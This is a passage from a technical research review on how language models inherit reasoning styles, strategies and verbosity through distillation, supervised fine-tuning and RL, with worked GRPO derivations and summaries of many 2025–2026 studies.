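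The model also got around the ban, in one problem by switching to Chinese where it would have expressed doubt or changed its approach. GPT-4o, as the judge, still found 4.4 changes of perspective per AIME 2024 response, down from 7.9. The model had evidently learned something more general than a list of English words. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that the words themselves help, because banning a word as common as "but" makes any text awkward to write, which could itself cause errors.

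Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, argue that students copy the length of the teacher's reasoning but do not learn when long reasoning is needed. They gave 14 models reasoning tasks on which people had already been timed, and checked whether the models wrote more on the problems that took people longer. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for six models distilled from it. Ordinary chat versions of the same six models, told to think step by step, reached 0.53.

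They also report that distillation multiplied length by about 2.44 regardless of problem difficulty. The multiplier can't have been the same for every problem, because multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to its logarithm, and the correlation, which they computed on logarithms, would have stayed at 0.53. The students must have lengthened their reasoning more on some problems than on others, in a way that tracked human difficulty less well. The chat versions are also an imperfect baseline, because Rawat and colleagues list untuned checkpoints as the starting points for five of the six students. And the students were more accurate than the chat versions on average (90.0% against 85.7%), so they had learned something useful even if they distributed length poorly across problems.

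The branching in Li and colleagues' study is also ambiguous. Their instructions to the labelling model gave "perhaps" and "alternatively" as signs of a proposal, so the number of proposals counted depends partly on word choice. The deletion experiment is stronger evidence of a difference in substance, because it removed steps at random without using the labels.

The two sides are compatible if a student learns a teacher's moves, such as doubting a result or trying another approach, more easily than it learns when to make them. That would give RL a promising start, because answer rewards can favour a well-timed check over a pointless one. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a way to study such cases by comparing how probable each of a distilled model's sentences is under the teacher and under the original student. This shows which sentences come mainly from the teacher and which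 the student would have written anyway, but not whether a sentence helped.

### When another model's style makes a student worse

Copying another model's style can damage abilities the student model already had. In experiments from May 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Some did much worse on mathematics, especially on harder problems, and removing the few mathematics prompts from the training data made no difference.

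The researchers' tentative explanation is that the student has to reason in an unfamiliar style and is bad at it. They first tried three others:

- **The teacher was weak.** Qwen models also got worse after training on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are much stronger than they are.
- **The text was too surprising.** Lists of numbers written by the teacher were harder for the student to predict than chat replies, but they did less harm.
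- **Training damaged the whole model.** The researchers trained a student to write like the teacher only when the prompt contained a certain tag. With a different tag, it reasoned as well as before.

The best evidence for the style explanation is that the student's mathematical ability was easy to restore. A small amount of training on chat replies that the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its mathematics score. Starting the student's answer with a few lines written by its original version also helped. Qwen3 models trained only on replies, with their reasoning mode switched off, reasoned well once the researchers switched it back on.

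Other results are harder to explain this way. The 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered only partly after an update to all of its weights. Putting examples of the teacher's writing in the training prompts, so that the student need not adopt the style as its own, protected some models but not others. Students also lost almost nothing when they trained on replies they had written themselves in the voice of a pirate, which was hardly familiar to them. The important factor may be how a model breaks a problem down and lays out its work, which need not change when it writes like a pirate. RL on mathematics also often restored lost ability, but not consistently enough for developers to count on it to undo the effects of a bad choice of teacher.

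Distillation probably helped so much in the other studies because the students of Li and colleagues and of Hu, Lu and colleagues were base models, which had no practised style of reasoning to lose, whereas the students in the May experiments had already been through post-training. As a possible remedy, *TraceForge* (2026) explores keeping a strong teacher's answer and writing new reasoning for it in the style of the student's own model family. It cites earlier work in which training on artificially reconstructed traces sometimes worked better than training on the originals but gave weaker results in coding, possibly because of a mismatch in style and format.

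### From one generation to the next

The teacher is often a model that was itself trained with RL. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful traces, and mix them into the pretraining or SFT data of its successor. DeepSeek did this within a single project when it built R1's first examples from R1-Zero's correct traces. The newer model then starts with habits that RL has already shaped in the older one.

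Keeping only correct traces doesn't remove useless habits. In the earlier worked example, the word "hmm" appeared in 77% of traces after RL. If the developer keeps only the correct traces from that model, 81% of them contain "hmm". A model trained on those traces learns to write it at about that rate before its own RL begins.

OpenAI found such a loop when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. Model responses containing the word had ended up in SFT data, and GPT-5.5's data included many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it was never released with the "Nerdy" personality, whose style reward had favoured them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

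These traces may also pass on values. Forethought considers the objection that companies select most traces for success and can easily track and replace the few chosen for the values they express. It replies that filtering may not be enough, citing experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Forethought expects developers to be able to correct a narrow, noticeable behaviour with new data, but thinks broad attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

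Habits may also pass between different companies' models. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, R1 ranked well above the other candidate teachers. DeepSeek released R1 after the QwQ preview but before the final version. When they applied the method to R1, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. They call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another, and the method could identify a closely related model instead of the actual teacher.

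## Which copied patterns survive training on answers

By the time RL begins, a model has usually learned several ways of writing a solution from a teacher, its pretraining text or both. To find out how training on answers affects them, researchers have taught models patterns that a script can recognise and counted those patterns during RL. RL affects patterns that are whole strategies differently from those that are only wording, although the distinction between the two is less clear than it first appears.

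### When one format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. It combined general mathematical text with worked solutions from up to three collections, each with its own format. TinyGSM answers school word problems with short, regular programs. OpenMathInstruct1 also uses code, but in a different layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains its solutions in ordinary prose. The models learned these formats through next-token prediction, which SFT also uses. RL then rewarded correct answers to GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. Most runs used PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

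In every data mixture the researchers tried, one format came to dominate during RL, and it wasn't always the one that was most common at the start. One model with 150 million parameters was trained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but within one pass through the RL problems it was writing mostly TinyGSM-style programs. Another model, trained on eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar split. Its TinyGSM-style solutions were still more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant. This model ended up less accurate than the first, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training.

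Frequency and success both matter because RL can only reinforce correct solutions that the model writes. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that solutions in the TinyGSM format are right 30% of the time and those in the other format 10%. Out of 100 samples, 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 correct solutions are in the TinyGSM format and 62 × 0.1 = 6.2 are in the other, so the rarer format supplies most of what RL reinforces. If the other format is right 20% of the time instead, it supplies 12.4 correct solutions and dominates the early updates because the model uses it more often.

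TinyGSM's low starting frequency can't be the whole explanation. Counting only these two formats, TinyGSM makes up 31% of the samples in the second case but 40% of the correct ones, so with fixed success rates it would keep gaining and eventually win, only later. Either the success rates changed during training, perhaps because the model had practised the OpenMathInstruct1 format so much more, or chance early in the run favoured OpenMathInstruct1. Huang, Xu and Li prove that RL can settle on a strategy that isn't the most accurate, which makes chance a real possibility, although their proof covers GRPO and its variants rather than PPO.

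When Zhao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on all three collections, RL drove it toward prose solutions, even though prose had been its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM programs had been more accurate. A 150-million-parameter model with the same training data had settled on TinyGSM programs, as usual. The larger model finished with higher accuracy, and the researchers suggest that it had more capacity to solve problems in prose.

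If that's right, the format most likely to survive is the one that can improve most under RL. This weakens the advice to measure before RL which traits go with correct answers. The covariance formula assumes that the success rate of each type of trace stays fixed, and here it would have favoured the wrong format.

One format didn't always take over completely. With a KL penalty weight of 0.001, a small model ended up writing only TinyGSM-style programs. Raising the weight to 0.01 let some prose solutions survive, with about the same final accuracy. The mix of formats also changed only slightly when the researchers replaced PPO with rounds of filtering, in which they sampled 64 solutions per problem and fine-tuned on the distinct correct ones. They think this is because each round started from the original model, whereas in the earlier filtering example each round built on the last.

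### A strategy for each kind of problem

GSM8K problems are similar enough for one format to work on all of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used symbol-arithmetic puzzles for which no single strategy always works. Half of the puzzles give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, which suits applying the operations in order (forward reasoning). The other half, like the worksheet problem about 40, give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end (backward reasoning).

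They trained one model on forward solutions only, one on backward solutions only, and one on a mixture in which chance decided which strategy each example used. All three scored about 80% on puzzles with two to five operations, like those in their SFT data. RL then used puzzles with six to nine operations, and the models came apart. These are their scores on the longer puzzles:

| Strategies taught in SFT | After SFT | After RL | After RL, find the result | After RL, find the start |
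|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The single-strategy models levelled off near 60% and 50% because they had no other strategy for the puzzles that theirs didn't suit. The mixed model at first used its strategies more or less at random. Within about 40 RL steps it had learned to match the strategy to the puzzle, and it reached 95% or more in all three runs.

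Models took longer to get better at a strategy than to learn when to use it, and they needed harder puzzles to do so. When RL used only the shorter puzzles, the mixed model improved to 60.0% on the longer ones, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute to better choices between strategies. The single-strategy models got slightly worse.

This kind of selection makes overall counts misleading. In further runs, 75% or 90% of the RL puzzles asked for a result, and the share of forward solutions rose to match. This rise did not show that RL favours forward reasoning, because the model was still choosing by puzzle type, and its accuracy was near perfect with every mixture. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the well-known growth of backtracking under RL may happen in a similar way, with the model learning which problems call for it. If so, a rise in backtracking on hard mathematics problems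 would be weak evidence of how often the model backtracks elsewhere.

Both strategies survived because each was the best choice for some of the puzzles, but their survival depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the mixed model earned a reward of only 51% to 54% in three of the four configurations tested, about what a single-strategy model earns. The paper reports only rewards for those runs, so it is unclear whether one strategy crowded out the other, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, or training broke down. In the fourth configuration, doubling the KL penalty brought the reward back to 96%.

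### Whether anything new appears

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge under RL. The forward-only model never started reasoning backward, although doing so would have solved nearly half of its problems. They also tested chains of small problems, in which each problem uses the answer to the one before. When the SFT data included some two-part chains, RL extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with another study, in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had.

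Chess allows a closer look at this question because an experimenter can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write a reasoning trace before choosing a move. The trace lists possible continuations of the game, without any English, and the model commits to one of them. The SFT traces came from continuations sampled from a pretrained chess model. RL used GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was correct.

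The researchers estimated the probability of each legal move before and after RL by sampling 128 traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. It also more often strengthened the model's preference for a wrong move while the correct move remained unlikely.

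This mostly doesn't contradict the finding that no new strategy appears, because a "nearly absent" move can still turn up in the samples. A move with a 5% chance appears in about a third of all groups of eight samples, and one with a 1% chance in about 8% of them, so RL will often have something to reinforce. A chess move is also a much smaller thing than a strategy. The models kept the method they learned from SFT, which was to list continuations and pick one. In two runs that the researchers examined closely, RL made the search broader and improved the moves it considered, but hardly made it deeper. The models still struggled with lines of more than five moves, which is consistent with RL improving a method without replacing it.

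The study does show that RL does more than exaggerate existing preferences. If that were all it did, each new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to some power α above 1, with the same α for every position. Shen and colleagues fitted this rule and found that it described the changes only moderately well, and that α varied a lot from one position to another.

It is harder to explain why RL strengthens wrong moves, since a wrong move receives no reward. However, the measurements come from test puzzles, while 70% of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The model may be applying habits that solve easy puzzles to hard ones, where they fail. If so, the persistence argument's fourth premise, that what holds on the training problems holds on other prompts, would not hold here.

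Language models with 32 billion parameters behave much like the chess models in this respect. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO and SimpleRL, two versions that other teams had trained by RL. Even at the positions in a response where RL had changed the next-token prediction most, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

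A developer who wants to remove a habit should be wary of SFT that only makes it rare, because RL may well bring the habit back if it helps the model reach right answers.

### Opening phrases that stay the same

The best evidence that wording can persist comes from a model that reasons about images and video. In *M3OPD-Reasoner*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.5-9B, which typically begins its reasoning by restating the task ("The user wants") and writes "Let's check". They trained some models from it directly with RL, and others with SFT before RL. The SFT used first-person traces with phrases such as "I need to" and "Let me check". Qwen3.5-9B itself wrote the traces for the image tasks, but it was given the correct answers. These traces were short and contained little checking, like the chemistry traces from Kimi K3.

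RL used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates per response instead of per token, with no KL penalty to keep the wording close to the starting model's. Accuracy made up 90% of the reward, and the other 10% was for closing the reasoning block properly and giving one boxed answer, so how the reasoning began did not directly affect the reward.

After RL, the models without SFT still began with "The user wants", while none of the first-person models did. The paper states this as a rule, without giving rates. It does give figures for other features, and those shown here are for the models trained on diagram-based science and mathematics problems. A loop is at least five repeated lines in a response, and hedging is the use of phrases like "probably" or "I'll go with".

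| Starting style | Stage | Length of reasoning (characters) | Responses with loops | Responses that hedge | Self-checks per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The user wants" | Before RL | 23,400 | 38% | 47% | 3.09 |
| "The user wants" | After RL | 11,300 | 16% | 44% | 2.57 |
| First person | After SFT, before RL | 2,800 | 1% | 19% | 2.02 |
| First person | After RL | 6,400 | 2% | 35% | 2.11 |

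Models that started at opposite extremes of reasoning length and hedging became more alike in both, but differences remained. This suggests that the task favours certain amounts of both, and that the starting style still matters when training stops. On video questions, the changes were larger for the models that had skipped SFT. Their reasoning shrank from 18,000 characters to 2,500, and hedging fell from 52% of responses to 22%. The video model with first-person SFT was already very brief and hardly changed.

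A pair of responses in the paper's appendix illustrates such a change. Before RL, a model with first-person SFT is asked how many umbrellas are in a picture. It starts "I need to count the umbrellas in the image" and gets the number wrong. After RL, it starts with the same sentence, then interrupts itself to recount and gets the number right. This pair may not be typical, because Nguyen and colleagues gave extra weight to questions where only one of the two responses was correct when they chose their examples.

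Why would an opening survive when so much after it changes? One reason follows directly from GRPO. The first token of every response to a problem has the same context, the problem itself. If all G responses in a group begin with the same token o₁, the total push on that token is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_1 \mid q) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_1 \mid q)\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0$$

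because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The same goes for the second token, and for every one after it until the responses diverge. With GSPO the sum isn't exactly zero, because the algorithm also takes each response's length into account. But there is a second protection. The slope of log π with respect to the token's own score in the network's output layer is 1 − π, so a token that the model writes 99.9% of the time has a slope of 0.001, against 0.5 for one that it writes half the time. RL can hardly move a phrase that the model always uses, whether the phrase is helpful or not.

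A phrase that only some of the responses contain has neither protection. Zhao and colleagues saw this in a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM. The model's programs included a docstring, a note describing what the program does, which it put sometimes in one kind of quotation mark and sometimes in another. The choice doesn't affect the program's answer, but the model settled on one kind during RL. That kind may have spread by association, as "hmm" did in the earlier example, or by chance.

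Meng and colleagues found that RL changed predictions most near the beginning of a response. This seems to conflict with the persistence of openings, but they applied RL directly to base models, without SFT, and these models probably had no settled way to begin. The researchers link the early changes to high-level decisions about how to approach the problem. They also measured position as a fraction of the response, so "near the beginning" could cover dozens of tokens in a long response, well past a stock opening phrase.

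### How much of the text changes

RL leaves most of the next-token predictions in a response almost unchanged. Meng and colleagues took responses that the RL models had written to AIME 2024 problems and compared the RL and base models' next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model changed the predictions at many more positions.

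The few changes had a large effect on accuracy. In one experiment, the base model wrote the response, and the SimpleRL model supplied the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. In the reverse experiment, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower the SimpleRL model's accuracy to the base model's level. Most of these substitutes looked reasonable in context but changed the direction of the reasoning later on.

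The small number of changed predictions doesn't show that style survives RL, because the measure isn't sensitive to style. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing "wait" at the start of each sentence, and RL raises this to 4%. The traces would contain about twice as many "wait"s per sentence, a change any reader could notice. Yet the divergence at each of those positions would be only about 0.002, and Meng and colleagues count a divergence as high only if it exceeds 0.1. They also dropped the least likely tokens before making most of their comparisons, so a change like this might not register at all.

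Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at whole responses instead. They sampled 256 responses per problem from base models, from versions trained by RL or by SFT on a reasoning model's traces, and from versions trained by both in turn. They then grouped responses whose text overlapped heavily and counted the groups. For the models with 1.5 billion parameters, the averages per problem were:

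| Model | Distinct correct responses, AIME 2024 | Distinct wrong responses, AIME 2024 | Distinct correct responses, AIME 2025 | Distinct wrong responses, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| RL only | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| SFT only | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

SFT added many new ways of reaching a correct answer, and RL after SFT sharply reduced the variety of wrong ones. Part of that reduction is automatic, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses to group. The fall in distinct correct responses is more informative, because it happened while the models were getting more problems right. The paper says that RL consistently reduces the number of distinct correct responses, but on AIME 2024 that number stayed level when RL followed SFT. On programming problems, with 7-billion-parameter models,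 the number fell from 48.9 to 26.6.

The grouping relies on overlapping text, so it can't distinguish a lost strategy from a lost way of phrasing one. In a second analysis, which sorted individual sentences by meaning, RL concentrated the reasoning on a smaller set of recurring steps, while SFT spread it over a larger set. Both results fit the takeovers that Zhao and colleagues saw in their small models. However, Matsutani and colleagues used models that different organisations had already trained on different data, so some of the contrast between SFT and RL may come from the data.

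### Which traits last

In these experiments, whether a trait survived RL depended mostly on whether it varied among the model's own responses. RL quickly favored the more successful strategies and solution formats when a model already used several, but left a strategy in place if the model knew no other. Opening phrases survived because nearly every response shared them. Length, looping and hedging, which vary from one response to the next even in a model with a consistent style, changed during RL.

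This suggests that developers who want a phrase to last should put it in every demonstration trace, since RL may remove a phrase that appears in only half of them, either through selection or by chance. Even putting a pattern in every example isn't always enough. DeepSeek prepared readable examples for R1, and the model still began to mix languages during RL. An opening occurs once per trace, but the model can switch languages at any word. If it kept to the right language for 99.9% of words, fewer than 1% of 5,000-word traces would be free of lapses, so the number of lapses would vary within nearly every group of responses. Traits that run through a whole trace, such as a cautious tone, are probably more like language than like openings.

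None of these six studies included the most direct test, which would be to write the same reasoning in two voices, mix the two sets of traces evenly in SFT, and track the proportion of each voice through RL in several runs with different seeds. If the persistence argument is right, the mixture should stay near half and half. The quotation marks in the TinyGSM programs are some evidence that it might not, but they are a single observation in a 150-million-parameter model.

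The experiments that control what the model learned beforehand all use small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and cover school arithmetic, symbol puzzles and chess. Shen and colleagues warn that their chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and answers that a program can check exactly, so the proportions they measured shouldn't be read as predictions for language models. Experiments on larger models, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, give more realistic evidence about wording but less control over where that wording came from. All six studies used tasks with checkable answers, and none measured a disposition such as refusing a harmful request, which a model may never have occasion to show while solving mathematics problems.

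## Length and verbosity

The length of a response is the number of tokens in it. Verbosity is the part that could be removed without changing the result, and redundancy is an estimate of how large that part is. A 10,000-token trace isn't verbose if solving the problem takes that many tokens.

If the persistence argument is right, outcome-based RL should favour useful length because it is related to correctness. Padding is unrelated to correctness, so it should stay about as common as it was after SFT, unless the training algorithm itself pushes response length up or down. The original form of GRPO does, although the direction depends on the run.

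### How much of a trace is padding

Prompts that ask a model to write less also change what it writes, so they don't isolate padding, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead stopped correct traces after the first step, then after the second and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted every step after the earliest cut that still produced the correct answer as redundant. In the worksheet example, the answer 7 appears in the second sentence, so everything after that, including the check, would count as redundant.

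| Model | Redundant steps, GSM8K | Redundant steps, MATH-500 | MATH-500, hardest problems | MATH-500, with GPT-4o-mini answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 31.0% |

These figures probably overstate the padding. The shortest cut leaves one step in place, so the test can't distinguish a useful first step from a problem the model could have answered without reasoning. The test also counts the rest of a trace as redundant after a single lucky guess at an early cut, even if the model would have answered wrongly at later cuts. A check that finds no mistake counts as padding too, although its result couldn't have been known beforehand. When GPT-4o-mini read the same partial traces and answered in the model's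 place, it needed more of the reasoning, especially with Qwen3's traces, but at least 31% of the steps were still redundant in every case.

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a simpler measure, how much a file-compression program can shrink a response. Repeated text compresses well, so this measure can detect when a model restates its results. It would miss an unnecessary check written in new words.

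Another approach is to measure how much accuracy the extra length adds. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model to work in three modes with different token limits. They tested it on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics contest for high-school students:

| Mode | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
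| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium added about 5,700 tokens and 22 points on each contest. Going from medium to high added another 12,700 tokens but only 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on HMMT. Tang and colleagues think that training the three modes together slightly lowered the high mode's scores, so the true gain from medium to high may be slightly larger.

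### Whether rewarding answers makes padding inevitable

Zhai and colleagues also argue that any reward based only on the answer leads to overlong reasoning. In their model, a problem requires K successful moves. At each step, the reasoner can attempt a move, which succeeds with probability p, or it can idle or stop. According to their theorem, if the reward does not penalize length, no policy with a finite expected number of steps is optimal.

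This claim can't be right as stated. A policy that keeps trying until it has made K successful moves and then stops is always correct, and takes K/p steps on average, or six steps when K = 3 and p = 0.5. The paper's own proof uses a policy of this kind.

The conclusion does hold if the reasoner can't tell whether it has made enough progress, because another attempt then always improves its chances a little. That may well describe a language model working on a hard problem. But it is a reason to keep searching, and padding never raises the reward in this theoretical model. The reward is therefore neutral toward padding, as the persistence argument assumes, so if padding grows during RL, something else must be causing it.

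### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, which DeepSeek linked to better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that GRPO's formula could also be responsible. Without the clipping rule and the KL penalty, each update follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

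where i runs over the G responses in the group and t over the tokens of each response. GRPO divides by the response length |o_i|, so each token in response i has a weight of A_i/|o_i|. It therefore penalises a wrong 1,000-token response a tenth as much per token as a wrong 100-token one. Among right answers, it favours short ones by giving each of their tokens a larger positive weight.

The correction, which Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every response by the same constant instead of by its own length. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The table compares the two for a group of four responses, with 1,000 as the constant:

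| Response | GRPO, weight per token | Dr. GRPO, weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

In this group, length is unrelated to correctness, so GRPO's weights cancel. Upward and downward updates balance among the short responses and among the long ones. The bias has an effect only when accuracy varies with length.

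Suppose that a quarter of a model's responses to a problem are 100 tokens long, half are 500 and a quarter are 1,000. The 500-token responses are right 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the average is 50%. The short and long responses are both 10 points below average, but GRPO's average weight per token is proportional to −0.1/100 for the short ones and −0.1/1,000 for the long ones. At a token where the model commits to one length or another, GRPO discourages the short responses ten times as strongly as the long ones. If the short responses disappeared first, the average length would rise from 525 to 667 tokens.

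Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Responses at first grew longer with both. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the correction's drawback is noisier updates.

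*R²PO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test on only 100 school word problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones had stayed at 212. With so few problems, the average for wrong answers may rest on very few responses.

### Why the correction can also lengthen responses

Tang and colleagues found almost the reverse in tests on a 104-billion-parameter model. Responses stayed about the same length when they divided each response's loss by its length, and grew longer when they didn't. They concluded that the undivided version gives long responses too much credit. But that version also penalises long wrong responses more in total, so it shouldn't favour length in general.

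*Cliff* (2026) offers a way to work out which effect wins. At every position, a model either ends its response or writes another token, so the total push on a group's tokens indicates the pressure to keep writing. If every token carries its response's full advantage, this total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,|o_i| = N_{\text{right}}\,A_{\text{right}}\,\big(\bar{L}_{\text{right}} - \bar{L}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

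where N_right is the number of right answers, A_right is the advantage of each, and the two L̄ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. The formula follows from the fact that the advantages in a group sum to zero. Without the division, then, RL lengthens responses when the right answers to a problem are longer than the wrong ones, and shortens them when the right answers are shorter. With the division, the total is simply the sum of the advantages, which is zero. That fits the flat length in Tang and colleagues' test.

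The two studies' results for the undivided version would agree if longer responses were more often right in Tang and colleagues' runs and less often right in Liu and colleagues' runs. The second condition is plausible, because *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones when another small Qwen model was trained with GRPO. But the formula can't explain why responses kept growing in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run, where it predicts no net push. It ignores where in a response each push falls, which may matter.

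The persistence argument's third premise, that the algorithm adds no pressure of its own, is therefore false for the original GRPO and closer to true for the corrected version. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, but that GSPO's clipping makes the push from right answers stronger, which shortens responses. Nguyen and colleagues used GSPO, so the algorithm may have caused some of the shortening they saw on image and video problems.

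### Starting from long or short examples

If a model's answers are too short for the problems it is given, longer ones will tend to be right more often, so RL should make its answers longer. R1-Zero, which started from a base model, fits this pattern. A model that has learned from long traces may already write more than it needs, and its longest responses may be the ones in which it got stuck.

Models that give long responses before RL tend to give shorter ones after it. In *DeReason* (2026), a model learned to write long responses from SFT, and RL then shortened its high-scoring responses from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that responses to programming problems got shorter for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B.

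*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides the best evidence that the correlation between length and reward determines whether reasoning gets longer or shorter. The study rewarded models based on the probability they assigned to the reference answer after their own reasoning. When the reward was the logarithm of that probability, longer reasoning at first correlated with lower rewards, and the reasoning became shorter. When the reward was the probability itself, there was no such correlation and no early drop in length. In subjects with checkable answers, length later recovered under the logarithmic reward.

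Changes in length can also spread to prompts that don't call for them, contrary to the persistence argument's fourth premise. Tang and colleagues found that responses grew even on simple questions their model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Such questions contribute nothing to GRPO's updates once every response is correct, so the growth probably came from training on harder problems. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL with checkable answers shortened a small model's replies to chat prompts from 668 tokens to about 440, but its mathematics answers stayed close to their original length.

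Fine-tuning a model only on short traces to avoid verbosity can lead to lower scores after RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) compared models fine-tuned on the shortest traces in a dataset, the longest ones, a random sample or a mixture, and then trained with GRPO. For Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, the shortest traces raised scores fastest during SFT but led to lower scores after RL than random traces did. Qwen3-4B did best after RL when it had learned from 10,000 of the longest traces and 10,000 of the shortest.

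The chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem would succeed predicted the final score better than the score after SFT did. For Llama3-8B, its rank correlation with the final score was 0.94, compared with 0.69 for ordinary accuracy. This makes sense if RL mainly selects among solutions a model can already produce.

The shortest traces in a dataset usually belong to its easiest problems, so Kang and colleagues may have removed the hard problems along with the long reasoning. Tang and colleagues instead took the shortest correct trace for each problem from their RL-trained model, had the model remove passages it classified as redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. The score on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, and a second round of RL, which normalized each response by its length, raised it to 92.5%. They didn't run the same pipeline with untrimmed traces,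 so the gain can't be attributed to brevity. Still, it suggests that short examples needn't limit a model's performance if they cover hard problems.

Some habits learned from examples last longer under RL than the examples' length does. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python code while it reasoned. They began RL either without SFT or after SFT on one of three sets of traces. In two existing sets, most traces ran code only once or twice, while their own set had many more traces that ran it repeatedly. The model trained on their set had the highest entropy throughout RL, meaning that it spread its probability over more possible next tokens and so kept exploring.

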